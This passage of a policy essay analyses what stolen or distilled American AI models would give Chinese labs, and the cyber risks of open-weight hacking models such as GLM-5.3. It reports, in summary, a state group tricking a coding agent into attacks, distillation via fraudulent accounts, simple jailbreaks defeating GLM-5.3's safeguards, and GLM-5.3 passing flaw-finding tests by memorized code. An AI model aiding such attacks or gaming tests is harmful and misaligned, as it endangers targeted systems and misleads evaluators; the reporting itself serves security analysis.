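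A thief would not get this help. Kimi K3 has an unusual design that makes it harder to reuse earlier calculations when a user sends a long text, and Moonshot gave vLLM's developers code that solves the problem. The vLLM developers also knew enough about the design to publish an explanation before the weights came out. Someone with only the weight file would have to work out the design and write the code themselves. But a reply to the forum question *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* suggested that the thief could infer quite a lot, because the file lists each block of numbers with its size and often a descriptive name.

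Banerjee thinks an attacker who can steal the weights has probably also stolen many of the laboratory's algorithmic secrets, and the software that runs the model would be an obvious target. He also suggests that if a company had trained a model on its internal documents, a thief could extract secrets by questioning it. One reader of his post doubted this because current models do not seem to have information about how their developers trained them.

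The mix of chips in Chinese data centres would also make a stolen model harder to use. Nvidia had 34 percent of China's market for data-centre AI chips in the first half of 2026 and Huawei had 28 percent, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Software written for Nvidia's chips does not run on Huawei's without changes, so a thief who wanted to use much of the country's computing power would have to adapt the model more than once. Chinese laboratories presumably have practice at this from their own models, which is one reason to expect adaptation to take less time in China than elsewhere.

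Greenblatt also expected AI to speed up the work. China's own models could help get the first copy of a stolen model running, and that copy could then help with the rest. Two months may therefore be a cautious guess for a Chinese laboratory in 2026.

### When AI speeds up AI research

The formula counts calendar months, but the progress made in a month depends on the speed of research. If AI makes research three times as fast, a seven-month gain equals 21 months of progress at the earlier pace. Banerjee imagines a GPT-8 that OpenAI uses internally and that makes its research five times as fast. A Chinese laboratory still working at the old speed would then need 35 months to make seven months of OpenAI's progress by itself.

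These figures apply only if the whole research process speeds up. Greenblatt's levels measure only researchers' labour, and faster labour can still leave people waiting for experiments to run. Suppose a project takes six months, of which researchers spend three thinking and programming and three waiting for chips to finish calculations. If AI makes the thinking and programming three times as fast, the project takes four months, so research is only one and a half times as fast. Seven months of research would then produce what previously took ten and a half. Even making labour ten times as fast would not quite double the pace of this project.

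Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research and development as a whole. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. But on November 29 Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

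Both statements could be true. AI did at least three quarters of the work on 91 percent of Google's code changes in September, up from 44 percent in April, but about 88 percent of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person. AI can also do most of the programming without making research much faster if programming was not what slowed research down. Kavukcuoglu may also have had later progress in mind, since Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18.

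The October finding is still the better evidence because Google was trying to measure the effect. Kavukcuoglu did not say how large it was, and Alphabet's plan to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026 could also explain faster releases. The October finding suggests that seven months of research in the autumn of 2026 produced little more progress than seven months had earlier, but it is one company's assessment of itself. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the extent and effects of automation are uncertain and that existing data, mostly benchmark scores, may not reflect what happens inside laboratories.

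There are reasons to expect a larger effect later. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that AI companies are trying especially hard to make their models good at AI research. AI research also suits current training methods, because it is often possible to check a result and try again.

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a theft under such conditions. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2, a fictional American model that triples the speed of its developer's progress on algorithms. The theft brings China closer, but China remains behind and has fewer chips. The scenario is a fictional forecast, so it is not evidence that a theft would have these effects. The AI Futures Project chose the date and the threefold speed-up, and Google's October finding suggests that the date was too early.

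### Chips as the limit

A stolen model can do only as much work as the thief's chips allow. According to Hyperstack, Moonshot recommends running its Kimi K3 model on groups of 64 or more AI chips with very fast connections between them. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, divided into 896 "experts", and uses only 16 experts for each token. Large groups of chips can share this work more efficiently, which makes each answer cheaper.

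One copy of the model can run on fewer than 64 chips. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3*, a page of technical documentation, lists setups that use 32 H200 chips or 16 of the newer GB200s. Hyperstack's 32 H100s cost $64 an hour to rent. Any government could afford that, so the need for chips would not stop a thief from running one copy or even a few hundred. It matters when the thief wants to run many thousands, for instance to replace the staff of a research laboratory.

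ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up every known source of Chinese computing power and estimates the total at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, with a plausible range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Chinese companies rent about a million of these in other countries. Putting stolen American weights on those chips would be risky, because somebody else owns the machines. The other 1.8 million are in China, and about a quarter of those are smuggled.

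If all 1.8 million chips ran a stolen model of Kimi K3's size in groups of 64, China would have about 28,000 copies, each able to handle many requests at once. China could not use all the chips this way, because they also serve customers and train Chinese models. A tenth of the chips would run about 2,800 copies.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI alone had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, about as many as ChinaTalk counts in all of China. OpenAI used around half of them for research and development, which would be enough to run 13,000 copies of a model on 64 chips each. Its computing power had quadrupled in each of the previous two years. The Chinese government could respond by taking chips from other uses, and half of the country's total would have matched OpenAI's 2025 research capacity. It would have been much harder to keep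 up with OpenAI's growth since then, or to match Google and Anthropic too.

National totals show the same imbalance. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips.

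However, these totals probably understate what China could do with a stolen model. They compare chips by how fast they calculate, which matters most in training. Running a finished model also requires moving data in and out of memory quickly. Nvidia designed its H20 for the Chinese market, so it calculates slowly to comply with export rules, but it has fast memory. ChinaTalk counts China's 1.5 million H20s as 224,000 H100s, but considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at running models. If each H20 counted as one H100, the total inside China would rise from 1.8 million to about 3.1 million. This supports Greenblatt's view that export controls have to cover chips that are good at running models, not just those suitable for large training runs.

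The technology commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*, describes how the American government and American laboratories tried in November to cut off China's access to smuggled and rented chips at the same time. If they succeed, Chinese laboratories will have fewer chips to run models on, stolen or not.

More chips also improve a laboratory's results month after month, whereas stealing a model improves them once. *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition*, a response to DeepSeek's R1 published in Just Security, argues that efficient methods make chips more valuable, because a laboratory with more chips than DeepSeek can apply DeepSeek's techniques on a much larger scale. Models that reason step by step also give better answers when they can reason for longer. If AI systems do the work of employees, the number of chips a laboratory has could therefore determine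 both how many of these systems it can run and how well each one works.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* doubts that copying others' innovations can make up for a tenfold difference in computing power. A company that instantly understood a rival's new methods would still need perhaps three months to train a model with them, while the rival moved further ahead. A thief with the weights avoids that wait, but only for the stolen model. To build the next one, the thief has to pay for experiments, and Chinese companies such as Zhipu use much more computing power on experiments than on the final training run.

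A stolen model that speeds up research is a partial exception, because it raises the thief's pace as well as its starting point. Suppose the model triples the pace of research in the United States but only doubles it in China, which has fewer chips. Each month, China would still fall behind by what used to be a month's progress. If the theft were worth 21 months of progress at the old pace, China would be nearly level at first, but 21 months later it would be as far behind as it would have been at the start without the theft. Without the stolen model, it would fall behind twice as fast. The theft would be very valuable to China but would not put it in the lead.

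### Minor, useful and decisive thefts

Stealing an American model's weights adds little when a Chinese laboratory is about to release an equal model anyway. If China is four months behind a released American model and needs four months to adapt a copy, the formula gives a gain of zero. Selling access to the stolen model would not be worth much either. Banerjee argues that even a state could not compete with OpenAI on price, because it would have fewer chips and smaller economies of scale. He was thinking of Russia, but the point is relevant to China too because it is short of chips.

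Espionage needs far fewer copies of a model. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group that had tricked its coding agent into attacking about 30 organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the AI did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and that the group broke into a small number of its targets. The hackers had to use Anthropic's service, where the company could see them. With stolen weights, they could have run the same campaign on a few racks of their own chips without Anthropic knowing.

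Chinese hackers could now use Kimi K3 for cyberattacks, so stealing an American model would add only the difference in skill between the two. That difference was still large in July 2026, when the best closed models could complete difficult attacks that Kimi K3 could not. A theft would be useful to China for as long as such a difference lasted. The chip shortage would hardly matter, and a lead of a few months in hacking would be worth more than the same lead in office software, because finding a few unknown flaws in American systems can be valuable long after everyone has an equally good model.

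A theft would be decisive only if the stolen model could speed up research as a whole several times over and the thief had enough chips to run it on a large scale. The theft would also have to happen before Chinese laboratories had built something similar. Google's report suggests that Google had no such model in October 2026. If an American laboratory builds one, a theft would be more likely to deny the United States a decisive lead than to give China one, because China has a smaller share of the world's chips.

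Chips and weights therefore each make the other more valuable. If the United States let China buy many more advanced chips, stolen weights would become more useful to China, and American laboratories would have more reason to guard their weights.

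## Whether China caught up by copying American models' outputs

Test scores measure how far Chinese models trail American ones while Chinese laboratories can get answers from the American models. If the laboratories have kept up partly by training on those answers, they would be further behind without them, and the American lead may be worth more than the scores suggest. During 2026, American officials accused Chinese companies of keeping up this way with growing confidence. They have strong evidence that the companies collected answers on a large scale, but much weaker evidence of how much the answers helped.

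### How distillation works

A lab that wants to copy a skill from a rival's model, such as finding bugs in code, writes thousands of prompts that call for that skill. It sends them to the rival's service, saves the answers and discards the poor ones. It then trains its own model on the remaining prompts and answers. Each training step adjusts the model's weights slightly, making the model more likely to give the rival's answer to the same prompt.

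The laboratory can do this without the teacher's weights because it can estimate the teacher's probabilities from its answers. A language model gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one. If a teacher begins 70 percent of its answers to a question one way and 30 percent another way, a sample of a thousand answers will show roughly those proportions. Training minimises the average of −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's answer y after the prompt x. With unlimited answers, that average is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Two models with very different weights can have nearly the same probabilities, so the student's weights need not resemble the teacher's.

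Real students fall short of this because they are trained on a limited number of answers to the questions somebody thought to ask. Google researchers who published an early version of the method in 2015 trained the student directly on the teacher's probabilities. AI companies don't show customers enough of those probabilities, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026), so a rival has to train on the text instead. Interconnects is the newsletter of Nathan Lambert, who works on the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2.

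The size of the student model also matters. Epoch AI compared DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models trained on its answers. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 percent, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent, and a student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9 percent.

A teacher model can also generate practice tasks or grade the student model's attempts at them during reinforcement learning. The teacher's step-by-step reasoning is especially useful because it shows the student how to reach an answer, so companies often hide it. But distillation can only shorten or replace some stages of training, as Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, explained in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026).

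### The accusations and the replies

OpenAI had suspected DeepSeek of distillation since R1 came out. In February 2026, it told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to automatically collect answers from OpenAI's models and had hidden the source of their requests by routing them through other companies' services.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on February 23, 2026, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese laboratory, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers that spread requests over large networks of accounts and replaced any account that Anthropic banned. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

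Anthropic linked the accounts to the laboratories through internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. Some details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produced a substitute for Claude's hidden reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

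In June Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of using almost 25,000 accounts in an even larger campaign between April 22 and June 5. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), a report by the American think tank SCSP, compiles Anthropic's figures.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude (at least) | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Reasoning as an agent, software engineering, long tasks |
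| MiniMax | 13 million | Programming as an agent, using tools |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | Using tools and computers, programming, vision |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically acceptable answers |

These counts come from Anthropic, and nobody outside the company has verified them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping competitors, and it publicly supports export controls, which it says distillation undermines. But OpenAI and Google reported similar activity on their own services, so Anthropic probably did not mistake ordinary customers for rivals in every case.

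The American government made the same accusation in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported a warning from Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser. In a cable, the State Department told diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation US State Department upgrades AI theft accusations* (2026). The Chinese embassy in Washington denied the accusations and said Beijing took protecting intellectual property seriously.

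Kimi K3 made the dispute much more heated. On July 21, five days after Moonshot announced the model, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and spoke of finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones. The next day Kratsios accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Fable 5 on a large scale and of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Chow (2026) pointed out in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable 5's answers were used to train Kimi K3.

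National Business Daily, a Chinese newspaper, reported that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, had already denied that Kimi K3 was a distilled copy of existing models. Another employee, Randy Xian, sarcastically replied to Kratsios that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable had gone public on July 1 and Kimi K3 on July 15. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) also quoted specialists who called the accusations reckless and noted that nobody holds copyright in a model's answers.

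Xian's reply is only partly convincing. It leaves out the three days in June when Fable 5 was on sale before the Commerce Department's order. A laboratory can also add another model's answers late in training, and MiniMax's quick change of target shows that a company that already has accounts can start collecting them almost at once. But Moonshot must have done most of the work on a model of 2.8 trillion parameters before Fable 5 was released. Fable 5 could have improved Kimi K3 in the last weeks of training, but any larger contribution must have come from older models.

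On September 8, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies described distillation as "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). This time they stated outright that Moonshot had used data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They also said Zhipu had used GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning.

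The agencies also criticized the best-known figure in the debate, DeepSeek's reported cost of $5.6 million for training V3, the model underlying R1. They said it leaves out what it would have cost to obtain the distilled data honestly. That is a fair objection, but SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies offered no cost estimate of their own. Many of the American models they listed as DeepSeek's targets, such as GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out months after R1. Those models may have helped later versions, but they cannot explain R1, whose release alarmed Washington in January 2025.

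The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker claim than saying Beijing directed them. Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesman, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

On November 20, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party made the broadest claim, attributing much of China's apparent progress to extracted capabilities. The committees added that American firms were helping to supply data for training Chinese models. They had spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese models, and they requested documents from three such companies: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Those companies could explain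 why they had chosen a Chinese model but probably not how its developer had trained it. On distillation, the committees drew on other people's investigations, including the September advisory, and on classified briefings that outsiders cannot assess, so their report adds political weight to the accusation but little public evidence.

### How much the answers helped

Settling the question would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the American models' outputs, and comparing the results. Only the laboratory that built the model could do that. Even Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which calls for sanctions, concedes that the improvement from any one campaign is "difficult to measure from the outside". The improvement probably depends on which skill the laboratory wants, how its model is designed and how well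 it can work the outputs into its own training.

If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, as Lambert assumed, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 billion to 400 billion tokens between them. That is a lot for the later stages of training, when a model learns to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Lambert's own team used 20 billion tokens of this kind of data for Olmo 3.

Lambert considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. But at the same rate of tokens per exchange, they would come to between 1.5 billion and almost 4 billion tokens, and Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. The exchanges could therefore have improved DeepSeek's models, especially since the company allegedly used other American services too. More data doesn't guarantee a better model, however, and researchers have often found that training on a particular teacher model's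 answers unexpectedly makes a student model worse.

Epoch AI has made the most useful general estimate, though it calls the evidence patchy. It thinks distillation might let a laboratory come close to the frontier with several times less computing power, but probably not with ten times less, which is roughly the disadvantage many Chinese laboratories face. Better methods have been making training nearly three times as efficient each year, so a threefold saving would be worth about a year of progress, or less for a laboratory that was also adding chips. A year is probably too high, because it assumes that Chinese laboratories get the full saving in every skill. Still, distillation could be a large part of the reason Chinese models are only months behind, without accounting for most of what Chinese engineers do.

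Copying another model's outputs is of limited help in reinforcement learning, because a model learns from its own attempts at a task and another model's attempts cannot replace them. Generating those attempts uses most of the computing power in this kind of training, so a laboratory with a million of Claude's answers still needs its own chips and software for reinforcement learning.

Lambert has given distillation less credit as the year has gone on. In February, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that the best open models would most likely stay six to nine months behind the best closed ones. He attributed much of their ability to keep up to constant distillation from the strongest models on sale, but expected this to matter less as reinforcement learning became more important. A week later, in his response to Anthropic, he doubted that distillation was crucial in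 the later stages of Chinese training. By July, in *Kimi K3: The open-weights escalation*, he thought it had contributed to Kimi K3 only "to a relatively small degree", if at all. Lambert is enthusiastic about open models, but he has complained that people exaggerate how close they are to the frontier.

The timing of China's progress supports the lower estimates. By SCSP's reading of Epoch's index, the gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about three in January 2025, then grew to about nine by November 2025. Most of the catching up therefore happened before the campaigns that the agencies date from late 2024, and the gap grew while those campaigns were under way. Chinese laboratories may have distilled American models earlier undetected, and the gap might have grown faster without distillation. SCSP also warns that benchmark scores cannot separate the two sources of progress.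 But if copied answers were the main reason for China's progress, the gap would probably have kept closing as the copying increased.

### Methods that Chinese laboratories developed themselves

A model's answers contain almost no information about how its developer designed and trained it, so new designs and training methods are better evidence of a Chinese developer's independent ability than high benchmark scores are.

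Kimi K3 has several innovations that, according to Moonshot, make scaling up about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for Kimi K2. One is a form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones, that remains practical to compute when a text is very long. Another changes how information passes between the model's layers. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* (2026) reports that Moonshot published two of the innovations as papers with code, so outsiders can check how they work. Huang also credited a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. He claimed that it gets as much from 20 trillion tokens as others get from 40 trillion, which is harder to verify.

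DeepSeek also developed widely used methods, including a form of attention that takes less computation and GRPO, a reinforcement learning technique. Fedasiuk (2026) writes in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that R1's efficiency came mainly from a change in reinforcement learning, not from copying. He favours sanctions against companies that use fraudulent accounts, but thinks stopping this practice would slow Chinese progress without ending it.

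In China's state-run Science and Technology Daily, the commentator Hu Dingkun (2026) went further and argued that distillation could not produce a model as good as Kimi K3, just as copying homework does not earn top marks. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked Kimi K3 for other reasons, also accepted that distillation could not account for its performance. But Moonshot's original engineering does not rule out distillation, because a laboratory can invent its own form of attention and still train the finished model on Claude's answers. Hu quoted Lambert's praise of Moonshot but did not mention Lambert's view that distillation had helped open models keep up.

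Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, thought distillation, probably from Fable 5, clearly explained some of Kimi K3's capabilities but nowhere near all of them. In *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* (2026), he noted that the model's preliminary score on Epoch's index fell exactly on the trend line for Chinese models. If Fable 5 had given Moonshot an unusual boost, Kimi K3 should have scored above that line.

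On balance, Toner's assessment still looks right. She told senators that distillation gives Chinese developers some benefit but is unlikely to be the main reason they can follow American companies so closely. The agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development goes beyond the evidence they have made public, though they may know more than they have published.

### What dependence would mean for the American lead

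The more Chinese laboratories depend on the outputs of American models, the stronger the national-lead case for guarding weights becomes. Suppose Chinese laboratories are six months behind now but would be 12 months behind without distillation. The American lead in what laboratories can do independently would then be a year, and sceptics who cite the six-month gap would be underestimating it.

That larger lead exists only if Chinese laboratories lose access to American models' outputs, though. While they can still query Claude and GPT, they are six months behind in practice, and stealing a released model would save them no more than six months. The larger lead matters sooner for unreleased models, because Chinese laboratories cannot query them. A laboratory that relies heavily on other models' outputs will take longer to match an unreleased model, so it has more to gain by stealing one.

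Relying on American models' outputs need not keep China behind permanently, because a model trained on another model's answers can surpass it if the developer combines those answers with better training. Lambert points out that Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet was once ahead of its larger Opus, partly because it had learned so well from versions of Opus.

The same evidence also shows the limits of weight security, since the laboratories described in Anthropic's disclosures collected some 45 million exchanges without access to the weights. If distillation is the main way American capability reaches China, companies could spend years securing their weights and still lose much of their lead.

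To stop distillation, companies need different defences, such as checking who opens an account, watching for thousands of similar prompts and warning one another about suspicious networks. The September advisory also recommended quietly giving worse answers to suspected distillers. Innocent customers who ask a lot of questions could also get worse answers without knowing it. Lambert thinks blocking distillation entirely is almost impossible while companies sell access to their best models.

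Toner warns against the opposite mistake of concentrating on distillation and neglecting intruders and insiders. She calls the models themselves the companies' crown jewels.

### How closing off distillation would affect theft

A company could make distillation much harder by catching more of the fraudulent accounts or by keeping its best models for itself and a few trusted customers. Either would make its weights more valuable to a Chinese laboratory. In the example above, the public gap would grow from six months to 12. If unreleased models are two months further ahead and a stolen one takes two months to adapt, the laboratory would gain 12 months from theft instead of six.

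Stolen weights would also replace the missing teacher, and would be more useful than paid access. Someone who holds the weights can see the teacher's exact probabilities and hidden reasoning, which paying customers cannot, and the developer can't secretly make the answers worse. The thief would have to generate the answers on its own chips, whereas a distiller uses American companies' chips. At RAND's 2024 price of half a cent per thousand tokens, even 400 billion tokens would cost $2 million. A current model might cost several times as much to run, but a large laboratory could still easily afford it.

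This gives Chinese laboratories a reason to try theft when other routes close. According to Just Security, Chinese companies have responded to each new chip restriction with smuggling, front companies or machines rented abroad. Mahmood told a House committee in April that Chinese methods of acquiring American AI were "inherently escalatory". Stealing weights is much harder than opening false accounts and would probably require help from the Chinese state, so many companies that now distil could not simply switch to theft. But a government that had tolerated distillation might become more willing to steal on their behalf.

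If distillation were closed off, Chinese laboratories that depend on it would suffer a temporary setback and then find other data, according to Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* (2026). Independent laboratories such as Moonshot would suffer most, while ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of data from their own products. If that is right, closing off distillation would raise the value of stolen weights for only a year or two.

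How much more the weights would be worth to a thief depends, like the American lead, on how much distillation has contributed to China's progress. If it contributed little, ending it would barely widen the gap, and the weights would be worth about as much to a thief as they are now. If it contributed a great deal, ending it would restore much of the lead and give China a strong reason to steal the weights. The American crackdown that began in the autumn may show which is closer to the truth, but its effect will be hard to separate from that of the government's chip restrictions. In either case, a company that plans to cut off distillers should strengthen the protection of its weights first, because it can ban accounts within days but would need years to reach SL4.

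## What guarding weights still prevents when near-equal models are free

On August 28, 2026, Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Less than five months earlier, Anthropic had kept a model with similar skills off the market so that defenders could use it before criminals had anything like it. A criminal gang that could have got its own copy of such a model in April only by stealing it could download one by September. If thieves can soon get a near-equal model for free, guarding the original seems to achieve little. This objection threatens the safety case for guarding weights more than any argument about which country leads.

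### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic was cautious about Claude Mythos Preview because the model could write exploits, programs that use a flaw to take control of other software. An older model, Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which succeeded 181 times. Nobody had trained it specifically for security work, and according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the skill came from training in programming, reasoning and working autonomously.

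When Anthropic announced the model on April 7, it offered access only through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that maintain important software. Members included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 others. Anthropic gave them $100 million in credits, enough to buy up to 800 billion output tokens at the model's price, and donated $4 million to organisations that maintain open-source software.

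Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic report that the members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Epoch AI collected comments from companies that had used the model. One company reported that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) in under three weeks. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks noted that Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them decide which minor flaws to fix.

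Epoch AI doubts that these results prove a large improvement in finding flaws. Earlier models might have found many of the same ones if somebody had spent as much money on the search. The Firefox experiment cannot settle this, because it measured how well the models exploited flaws that Opus 4.6 had already found. But it does show a large improvement in exploiting flaws, which matters more than finding them if someone steals the model, because an attacker needs a working exploit and a defender can often repair a flaw without one. A stolen Mythos Preview might therefore have helped attackers more than the original helped defenders.

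### Zhipu's two-week delay

On August 14, Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During that time, selected security partners could work with the model in controlled environments. Zhipu had deliberately let GLM-5.3 practise finding flaws, but the model card, *GLM-5.3*, says its hacking ability developed faster than the company had expected, with the largest gains in the later stages of an attack. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that Zhipu's precautions were temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of hacking.

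The weights appeared on Hugging Face on August 28. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) notes that the licence is not the permissive MIT licence of GLM-5.2, though licence terms are unlikely to deter a criminal. The model also needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, which KIberblick considers a brutal hurdle. It is one for someone with a home computer, but three H100 chips have 240 gigabytes between them and would cost about $6 an hour to rent at the price Hyperstack charged in July.

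Zhipu published its own test results. CyberGym measures how well a model finds known flaws in programs, and ExploitBench measures how far it gets in exploiting them.

| Model | CyberGym (percent) | ExploitBench (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 77.2 | 24.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5 | 54.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6 | 76.5 |
| Mythos 5 | 83.8 | 78.0 |

GLM-5.3 therefore matched the best American models of the summer at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them. Its ExploitBench score is close to the 57 percent CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. The comparison is rough because different people ran the tests, but CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 21 and later 24 percent, so Zhipu's figures do not look inflated.

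The scores for finding flaws are more suspect. In October the security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could spot flaws that researchers had planted in open-source programs. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in about 80 percent of the successful attempts Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code memorized in training. A model that has memorized the unflawed version of a program can spot the change without much skill. CyberGym consists of known flaws, so memorization may help there too. But Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so the comparison between countries may still be fair.

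Independent testers broadly confirmed the improvement. On September 17, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. In October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Irregular tested the model on 13 simulated attacks, each requiring a long series of dependent steps. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Three out of 13 is still modest, and AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that the model trails the leaders.

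GLM-5.3's safeguards were much weaker than its capabilities. The reporters Baptista and Chen describe how Zhipu added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. A private copy has only the training, without the screening or monitoring. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, and none of those techniques worked on Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. In Irregular's simulated attacks, GLM-5.3 refused no tasks.

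Anthropic has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells models that compete with GLM-5.3, which is free, and because the danger of GLM-5.3 helps justify its decision to restrict Mythos Preview. Its comparison of GLM-5.3's safeguards with Claude's warrants the most caution. The claim that GLM-5.3 is capable at hacking is better supported, because CAISI and the Japanese institute reached similar conclusions and Zhipu said so first, although Zhipu has its own reason to advertise the model's power.

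*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm about open models may exceed the threat. Its evidence is the joint British and American test in July, in which Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in. But Kimi K3 scored only 32 percent on ExploitBench in Zhipu's tests, so its failures are weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which scored 54 percent. A record of what criminals have done with GLM-5.3 would be a better basis for judging the threat, but none of these tests can provide one.

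### The argument for an open shield

Zhipu presented the release as a way to help defenders. It argued, according to Baptista and Chen, that small security teams and volunteers who maintain open-source software should have advanced tools too, and that a few companies with closed models should not control those tools. Zhipu offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, and it claims that its models have found more than 2,400, over 1,000 of them critical or serious.

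Hugging Face's experience in July supports this argument. When the company investigated the attack by OpenAI's models, American frontier models declined to help because of their safeguards, so it turned to GLM-5.2. A defender analysing an attack has to ask many of the same questions as an attacker, and a cautious model may refuse both. Anthropic also chose which organisations could join Glasswing.

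Some critics go further and argue that American restrictions do not slow the spread of such models at all. SecureWorld's *Alert* attributes versions of this view to the security researcher Niels Provos and to Saif Khan, who helped design American export controls. They object to restricting American models without a credible plan for when rivals build comparable open ones. Doing so, they argue, leaves the distribution of open models to Beijing and limits what defenders can do.

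This is a good argument against keeping tools from defenders, but it does not show that thefts are harmless. Glasswing was a plan for the day when comparable models became free, although it covered too few organisations. Zhipu also gave security partners a head start before it published the weights, which would have been pointless if it didn't matter who got the model first. Zhipu and Anthropic disagree about how long the head start should last and whether it should end with publication.

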